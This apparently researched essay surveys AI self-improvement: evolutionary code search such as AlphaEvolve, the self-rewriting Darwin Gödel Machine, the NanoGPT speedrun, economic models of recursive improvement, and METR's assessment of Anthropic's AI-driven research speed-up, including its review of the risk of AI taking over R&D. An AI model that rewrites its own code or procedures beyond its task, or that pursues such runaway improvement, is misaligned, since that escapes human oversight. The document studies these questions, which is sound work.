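1. It takes a parent program from its database, along with other good programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. An evaluator supplied by the user runs the edited program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that bad candidates use little computing time.
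5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the model's edits as mutations and the evaluator as a fitness function. But the edits fall between blind variation and directed design. In one example, the model replaces a training method with a newer variant, with the explanation that the variant usually works better.

Better-aimed changes seem to greatly reduce the number of trials needed. FunSearch used millions of language model outputs, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. The systems differ in other ways, but AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues gave it only a small model. It also did worse when the model received the same initial program every time, so the gains depend on accumulated changes as well as the model's knowledge.

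AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and no one had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve found the new method after making 15 mutations to a search program. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Some improvements were tiny, as one would expect near an optimum. For a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the best known bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

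Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a piece of code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. The code must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save.

The evaluator is the main restriction, because AlphaEvolve can't work on problems whose answers need manual experiments to check. Writing a good evaluator can also be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

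*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of loop to the agent that makes the changes. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. In practice, most changes can't be proved to help, so the Darwin version tests each one instead.

The search started from one simple agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

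The first agent solved 20% of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. At two points in the best agent's lineage, a new agent scored worse than its parent but later led to a better one. The system improved less when it kept only its latest agent or when the original agent made all the changes.

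On Polyglot, a second programming benchmark, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A search that keeps the best of many noisy scores partly selects for luck, and the gain here was about a third smaller on the full benchmark.

SWE-bench has since lost much of its credibility. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. The 50% score is therefore a poor measure of absolute ability. The improvement is harder to dismiss, because the agent used the same language model at the start and end. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although its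 search had not used Polyglot.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't improve its language model or its rules for choosing parents. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) covers Hyperagents, a system from the same year that can also edit the procedure that modifies it. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) describes a system that proposes, runs and checks its own experiments, and claimed record results for it on three benchmarks, including one that tests how fast it can train a small model.

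### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most of these projects report a single run or a final score, but the NanoGPT speedrun has a longer public record. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything except the text, and they must repeat their runs to show that the result isn't luck. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the first 21 records, beginning with Karpathy's version. The last column is calculated from Jordan's times.

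| No. | Date | Minutes | Main change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 | Starting version | – |
| 2 | 6 June | 31.4 | Better step size and position encoding | 30% |
| 3 | 4 October | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser | 21% |
| 4 | 11 October | 22.3 | Improvements to Muon | 10% |
| 5 | 14 October | 15.2 | Several newer architecture details | 32% |
| 6 | 18 October | 13.1 | Muon's work spread across the chips | 14% |
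| 7 | 18 October | 12.0 | Newer version of a software library | 8% |
| 8 | 3 November | 10.8 | Separate parameters for reading and predicting words | 10% |
| 9 | 6 November | 8.2 | Extra connections that bypass layers | 24% |
| 10 | 8 November | 7.8 | Lower-precision numbers | 5% |
| 11 | 10 November | 7.2 | More bypass connections, larger steps | 8% |
| 12 | 19 November | 5.03 | Faster attention over longer texts | 30% |
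| 13 | 24 November | 4.66 | Attention span that grows during training | 7% |
| 14 | 4 December | 4.41 | Extra word information in the attention layers | 5% |
| 15 | 8 December | 3.95 | Rearranged word information, faster code | 10% |
| 16 | 10 December | 3.80 | Changes to attention | 4% |
| 17 | 17 December | 3.57 | Less word information, one attention layer fewer | 6% |
| 18 | 4 January 2025 | 3.4 | Tighter limit on output values | 5% |
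| 19 | 13 January | 3.142 | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer | 8% |
| 20 | 16 January | 2.992 | Merged parameters and other adjustments | 5% |
| 21 | 26 January | 2.933 | Less text per training step | 2% |

No record halved the previous time. Five of the twenty steps each cut the time by more than 20%, and together they account for 59% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Orr predicted this pattern of a few large steps and many small ones, although the size of each step here depends partly on how many changes contestants bundle into one record.

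METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes. Grouping them shows how much the steps have shrunk:

| Records | Period | Final time in minutes | Average time saved per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–7 | June to October 2024 | 12.0 | 20% |
| 8–14 | November to early December 2024 | 4.41 | 13% |
| 15–21 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 2.93 | 6% |
| 22–77 | February 2025 to March 2026 | 1.43 | 1.3% |

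Progress per month also slowed. The time halved about every two months up to record 21, but the next halving took about 13 months. A change to the timing rules added a few seconds to record 21, and the last row accounts for this. On a logarithmic axis, the curve bends in the same direction as the fitness curve of Lenski's bacteria.

The slowdown was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes a faster stretch in 2025 to 16 changes, each estimated to save between half a second and four seconds. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) reports a 5.6-second gain in January 2026, mostly from a new way of giving the model information about pairs of neighbouring words. By May, gains of that size were much harder to find. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a gain of 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments.

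The sources of the ideas help to explain the slowdown. METR classified the records with the help of an AI model and found that ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, while adapted ideas made it 3 times faster and ideas invented for the speedrun made it 1.6 times faster. Only one of the first 20 records, the Muon optimiser, used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Early contestants could draw on published methods, and progress slowed as later contestants had to invent more of their own. METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Ideas rated shallow or moderate accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold total speedup, or nearly 90% on a logarithmic scale.

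Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate, but so were many recent human records. Nobody has published how many failed attempts came before the agents' successes. One agent found a setting that the software had been silently ignoring, a bug that people had missed for months.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a much better count of trials. For two weeks, the company let OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work on a version of the contest in which entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and try to use as few training steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, and the best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but the winning combination relied heavily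 on human ideas that had appeared during the contest. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could beat the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

Sustained growth is hard in the speedrun because the model is small and the target error is fixed, so each record leaves less waste to remove. Leading developers have more room to improve, since larger computers can make new methods worthwhile. Some speedrun methods also work on larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 code to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2's score on one benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This 2.5-fold saving was smaller than the gain on the small model, which by then trained more than three times as fast. Muon has since been used to train the much larger Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

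### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar job. The model receives working code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026.

The ratio between these speedups is about 17, which exaggerates the difference in work done. If every improvement made the code 10% faster, a 3-fold speedup would take about a dozen improvements and a 52-fold speedup just over 40. By that count, the newer model found about three and a half times as many improvements. Later improvements also tend to be harder to find, as the speedrun shows, so neither ratio is a natural measure of ability.

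Every model starts from the same code and a clock measures the result, so no judge has to decide whether an idea sounds promising. The rise is therefore good evidence that newer models are much better at finding improvements of this kind. But the speedrun's methods are public, and recent models may have learned them in training, which could explain part of the rise.

The size of the speedup also depends on how wasteful the starting code was. Engineers have already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains leading models, so the same skill would produce far smaller gains there. AlphaEvolve made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, but this cut its total training time by only 1%. Timing the code also doesn't show whether a model would choose a worthwhile problem, which partly determines whether such gains compound across AI research.

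### Can small changes lead to a new design?

Sceptics argue that invention is a discrete search that can't succeed through small changes. Evolution and gradient descent can reach very different designs through chains of small, useful changes because each works on a common material, genes for evolution and parameters for gradient descent. Technology has no such material. Nobody arrived at the aeroplane by improving carriages, or at the nuclear bomb by adjusting the recipe for TNT. On this view, refining today's language models won't produce a fundamentally better kind of AI, which will have to come from another line of research.

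The usual reply is that new designs also start out weak. Early cars were only a little better than horses, and early refrigerators leaked ammonia into the ice. Inventors worked on them while most people still used the old technology, and buyers switched once the new one was slightly better. The best available performance therefore rose fairly smoothly, even though the design changed completely.

The Transformer fits this reply quite well. It replaced the LSTM's step-by-step summary, which no series of small adjustments would have done, but it relied on existing parts. Attention, the mechanism it uses to compare words, had improved machine translation three years earlier, when researchers added it to older networks. Its bypass connections came from image recognition.

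The sceptics are probably right that a search can get stuck if it changes only the current best design. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse without its archive of weaker agents, and Prime Intellect's agents needed new human ideas to keep improving. But the next design doesn't have to bring a jump in performance, because a search that pursues several lines of work can switch from one to another when they are about equally good. A jump is more likely if a new design stays useless until its last part is in place, or if its developers keep it secret until it is far ahead.

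## Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

The agents in the speedrun worked on small models, so their discoveries didn't improve the agents themselves. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion needs a closed loop, in which better AI finds better methods and those methods produce still better AI. In such a loop, better AI speeds progress by doing more research, but progress also slows because researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

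### The research equation

Economists describe this balance with an equation for the growth of a technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, measured by their compute-equivalent gain, and let R be the research effort per year. Then

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is a percentage of A per year, and δ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β.

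If research effort stays constant, growth keeps slowing, and A eventually rises in proportion to a power of time, t^(1/β). Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted a curve of this form to data on their bacteria. Their exponent of about 0.095 corresponds to a β of 10.5, so improvements very quickly became harder to find.

If research effort grows at a fixed rate n, A settles into exponential growth. Its growth rate g can stay constant only if the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which requires λn = βg, so g = r × n. If r is 1.2 and research effort doubles every ten months, for example, efficiency doubles every 8.3 months. Faster growth doesn't last, because difficulty then grows faster than the extra effort can offset. A technology can therefore improve exponentially for decades even though each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the number of people working on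 it also rises exponentially.

### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI does all the research and that R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ × A^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is greater than β), is exponential if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The last column below assumes the first doubling takes six months.

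| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 256 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. Quite small differences in r determine whether the feedback loop accelerates without limit or fades.

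In practice, only part of the research effort depends on how good the AI is. People and computers contribute the rest. If a 1% rise in A increases total research effort by φ%, and the other inputs keep growing at the rate n, the growth rate of A settles at

g = r × n / (1 − s), where s = φ × r

The product s measures the strength of the loop. When s is 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, so progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without the loop, then stays at that rate. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if s reaches 1. AI could therefore double the speed of its own development without starting an explosion. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham similarly distinguish AI that accelerates research from feedback strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

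### Estimates of r

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They compared the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind them, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

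A feedback loop is still possible when ideas get harder to find. Chip density grew about 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, so r was around 5. For the productivity of the whole American economy, r was only about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r differed because it depends on how much improvement people obtained before the difficulty rose. The high r for chips didn't cause an explosion because better chips couldn't do chip research by themselves.

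In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for other kinds of software, with wide intervals. The data seriously limit such estimates. When efficiency and effort both rise smoothly, researchers can learn only the ratio of their growth rates, so any error in either rate carries over directly into r. If the effort devoted to language models doubled every year, r would be 1 if methods improved 2-fold a year, 1.6 if 3-fold, and 3.3 if 10-fold. Published estimates of algorithmic progress cover that whole range and more.

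Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied such estimates to AI research in 2025, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They had to adjust the historical record in both directions. Crediting all the progress to additional researchers makes r too high, because AI companies also bought many more computers over the same years. Relying on measures of training efficiency makes r too low, because they leave out other improvements, such as better post-training. Eth and Davidson concluded that r could well be above 1 and that an explosion driven by software alone was plausible. In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the growth rate would rise or fall. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and if it is 3.6, each takes about 40% less time.

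### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and a company can't create more chips by thinking harder. A million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research effort is

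R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. In the table below, both start at 1 and only L increases.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

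When σ is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually stops progress from speeding up, however good the AI researchers are. But a small difference in σ could determine whether the maximum speed-up is twofold or 30-fold.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared how much each company spent on computing and on staff as the relative costs of the two changed. Their basic model gave a σ of about 2.6, which would mean that labour can replace computing power quite easily. When they assumed instead that experiments are useful only if they grow along with the largest models, σ came out close to zero, which would mean that labour can hardly replace computing power at all. The result therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

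Results from small experiments may not hold at scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a researcher who tested it only on tiny models would have underrated it. But developers find many bugs and reject many bad ideas with small runs, and automated researchers could plan each run more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson has also argued that evidence from ordinary industries is a poor guide to what happens when research labour grows a thousandfold.

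Better methods can also loosen the bottleneck by letting the same chips train more models of a given quality. With σ = 1, labour accounts for half of research effort in the formula, so if AI improves only the labour, φ is 0.5 and the loop accelerates by itself only if r is above 2. If better methods also proportionally reduce the compute each experiment needs, φ is 1 and r only has to be above 1. That gain disappears if developers have to use ever-larger experiments to learn anything new.

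### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had hardly any data from inside a company to test these arguments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly changed that. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and figures on staffing and on spending to run agents. According to Mowshowitz, it also interviewed about 15 key employees and wrote a full report of around 100 pages, much of which isn't public.

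METR's main result is the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one. Press accounts give several ranges, which refer to different things:

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same, under other methods of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
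| The same kind of comparison with all developers included | 1.4 | – |
| METR's judgement of Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026 | about 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | about 80% | very uncertain |

The estimate rose as the data came to include newer models. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and that METR said its own figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't yet released.

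METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but it is much less sure how much AI contributed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. The gains came mainly from people working with AI assistants, and AI systems had not yet done major, high-impact training work independently.

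Anthropic's employees report far larger effects on their own work. According to The Indian Express, users of the most capable internal model said in informal polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. EconoTimes describes 12 as the highest estimate rather than the average. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for having too few respondents, coarse questions and a misleading framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

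METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's index covers tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work, and the company may have grown unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's practical effects. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or computing power for experiments would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the review and says it isn't confident.

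METR also reviewed a report Anthropic published in August on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI might take over research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the August report understated how much development had sped up.

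### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that information had been removed and which conclusions this affected. Outsiders can therefore examine the published index scores, but not most of METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

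In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He notes that OpenAI, by contrast, published in detail how often its agents succeed. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the review at all but wants Congress to obtain the full text, by subpoena if necessary.

A rival could probably use a list of the methods that worked, but it's hard to see how it could use just a percentage for AI's share of the gains and the reasoning behind it. METR had no fee at stake because it doesn't accept payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Still, METR itself says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

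### Other explanations for the faster pace

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that doesn't need AI to do any research. The best ECI scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't start rising faster until late 2025, also by a factor of about two. In that post, nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

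The argument explains why OpenAI's scores have hardly sped up a second time. OpenAI's researchers also use powerful coding agents, so a second speed-up should have appeared if agents had doubled the pace of research. Yet its internal index has risen only a little faster since August 2025 than the industry's best scores have since late 2024. METR's smaller figure of 1.4, which includes all developers, also fits this account better than it fits a general doubling caused by AI. But METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't tell whether those data answer the objection.

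Faster growth in spending and other inputs also appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam cites. This is consistent with METR's statement about compute, which concerns only the compute used for training, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI.

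Part of the change could also have been a single step. Forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The analysis is informal and uses few data points, and a jump alone cannot explain the unreleased models' results.

If Anthropic's new, steeper line came from a late gain from reasoning training, Anthropic should stay on that line in 2027, much as OpenAI stayed on its own line after 2024. If AI is now speeding up research by a growing amount, the line should keep getting steeper.

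### Cotra's calculation

If AI really has doubled Anthropic's pace, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the idea that ability depends on effective compute. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so better methods have to supply all of the extra growth. Suppose that compute and methods used to contribute equally, with one unit of growth each on a logarithmic scale. If total growth doubles to four units, compute still supplies one, so methods must supply three and improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty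 about how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, with σ = 1. Under these assumptions, research effort rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes about four to nine times the labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same gain in labour produces a smaller speed-up as time passes. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold gain in labour is needed. The research equation shows roughly how fast this effect builds up. Suppose that methods used to improve 3-fold a year, that λ is 1, and that methods have now improved 2.5 times as fast for three months. Sustaining that pace then requires about a 9-fold gain in labour if r is 2 and about a 14-fold gain if r is 1, compared with 6-fold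 at the start. Cotra's estimate is reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, as she acknowledges.

A tenfold gain in this sense means each researcher does ten days of work every day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because people have to coordinate and many tasks have to be done in sequence.

The result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, a match Cotra finds striking. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR considers the polls very weak evidence and Cotra's assumptions allow a wide range of answers. Kwa (2026) based his estimate on the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers'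 effective output. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His estimate covers an earlier period and only one kind of help, so it neither contradicts nor supports a later figure of ten.

Taken at face value, these numbers also imply that progress depends only weakly on labour. If a twelvefold gain in labour only doubles the pace, the pace rises roughly as labour to the power of 0.28, and another doubling would need another twelvefold gain. But the extra labour did have some effect. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour alone could never more than double research effort, so methods couldn't improve 2.5 times as fast without more computing power for experiments. If METR is right about the cause, the most severe version of the bottleneck argument is probably wrong.

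Cotra expects the gain to compound, because better AI will speed researchers up further. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. She also thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote only that it might meet this threshold imminently.

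### The AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. It then moved its expected dates later, but made them earlier again after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9. By that estimate, Anthropic was five months ahead of the original scenario.

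The group forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They reached these dates by several methods:

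| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
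| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is limited evidence because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so a mistake about what caused that company's speed-up would affect many of them. Davidson's model also gives a date only on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

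Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up selects unusual cases, in which AI is already strong at research and improving fast. This is the right procedure if the model and the measurement are sound, but such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt one or the other. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but reached no firm conclusions, and they warn that they published quickly. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

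Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. If METR measured the change correctly, the people who made the 2027 forecasts had recently underestimated it, and they may now be correcting too little or too much.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Naam (2026) argued the opposite in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, six weeks before METR published. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to progress very fast compared with other technologies. But he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He thinks companies have kept up the pace by using exponentially more resources, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

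If Naam's measure corresponds to the loop strength s, his estimate puts s between 0.1 and 0.2, which would eventually make progress 11–25% faster. METR's later figures suggest a stronger loop. If AI now makes methods at Anthropic improve two to three times as fast, as Cotra calculates, and if that pace has settled, s would be between a half and two-thirds. So METR's result, if it holds, counts against Naam's estimate but not against his main conclusion, because s would still be below 1.

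This comparison's weak point is its assumption that the pace has settled. The share of research that AI can do is still rising, and s rises with it. The loop may level off at a company that has automated half its research, but it might not level off once the company has automated all of it, provided that r is above 1 and experiments have enough computing power.

Naam's data come mostly from OpenAI, and Cotra's from a company that was catching up with its rivals. Naam argues that only more openness from the companies can resolve the disagreement. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

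## How AI compares with technology in general

Many technologies have improved exponentially for decades, so an exponential curve alone doesn't set AI apart. Technologies differ far more in how fast and how unevenly they improve. Researchers usually compare them by the cost of a fixed unit, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity, because few other measures apply to almost every technology.

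### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed the period to two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls exponentially with time:

p = p₀ × e^(−μt)

Here p is the cost, t is the time in years, and μ is the yearly rate of decline. If μ is 0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

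The engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different law in 1936, based on the cost of aeroplanes. Workers needed less labour for each plane as they gained experience. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only the cheaper manufacture of a fixed design, but later researchers have applied his formula to products whose designs also improved:

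p = B × X^(−w)

X is the total number of units ever made (cumulative production), B is a constant, and w measures how much experience helps. If w is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% each time X doubles.

The two laws suggest different policies. Under Moore's law a buyer can simply wait for a lower price, but under Wright's law the price falls only if somebody buys the expensive early units. Yet the laws make identical predictions as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. If X = X₀ × e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

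p = B × X₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with μ = w × g. For example, if cumulative production grows by 40% a year, g is 0.34, and a w of 0.32 makes the cost fall by about 10% a year.

The predictions differ only when production stops growing in this way. If the factories in this example made the same number of units every year from now on, cumulative production would take 3.5 years to double, then 7, then 14. Under Wright's law, the cost would fall by 20% with each doubling, and so more and more slowly, while under Moore's law it would keep falling by 10% a year.

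Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They repeatedly fitted the formulas to data up to a past date and forecast later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. For each technology, w was close to μ/g, as the algebra requires. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

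AI presents the same difficulty. Training compute, spending and research effort have all grown exponentially, so a fit to past data can't show how much AI would improve if they stopped growing.

### A random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each cost and treated departures from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a model in which they are permanent. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

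y(t) = y(t − 1) − μ + n(t)

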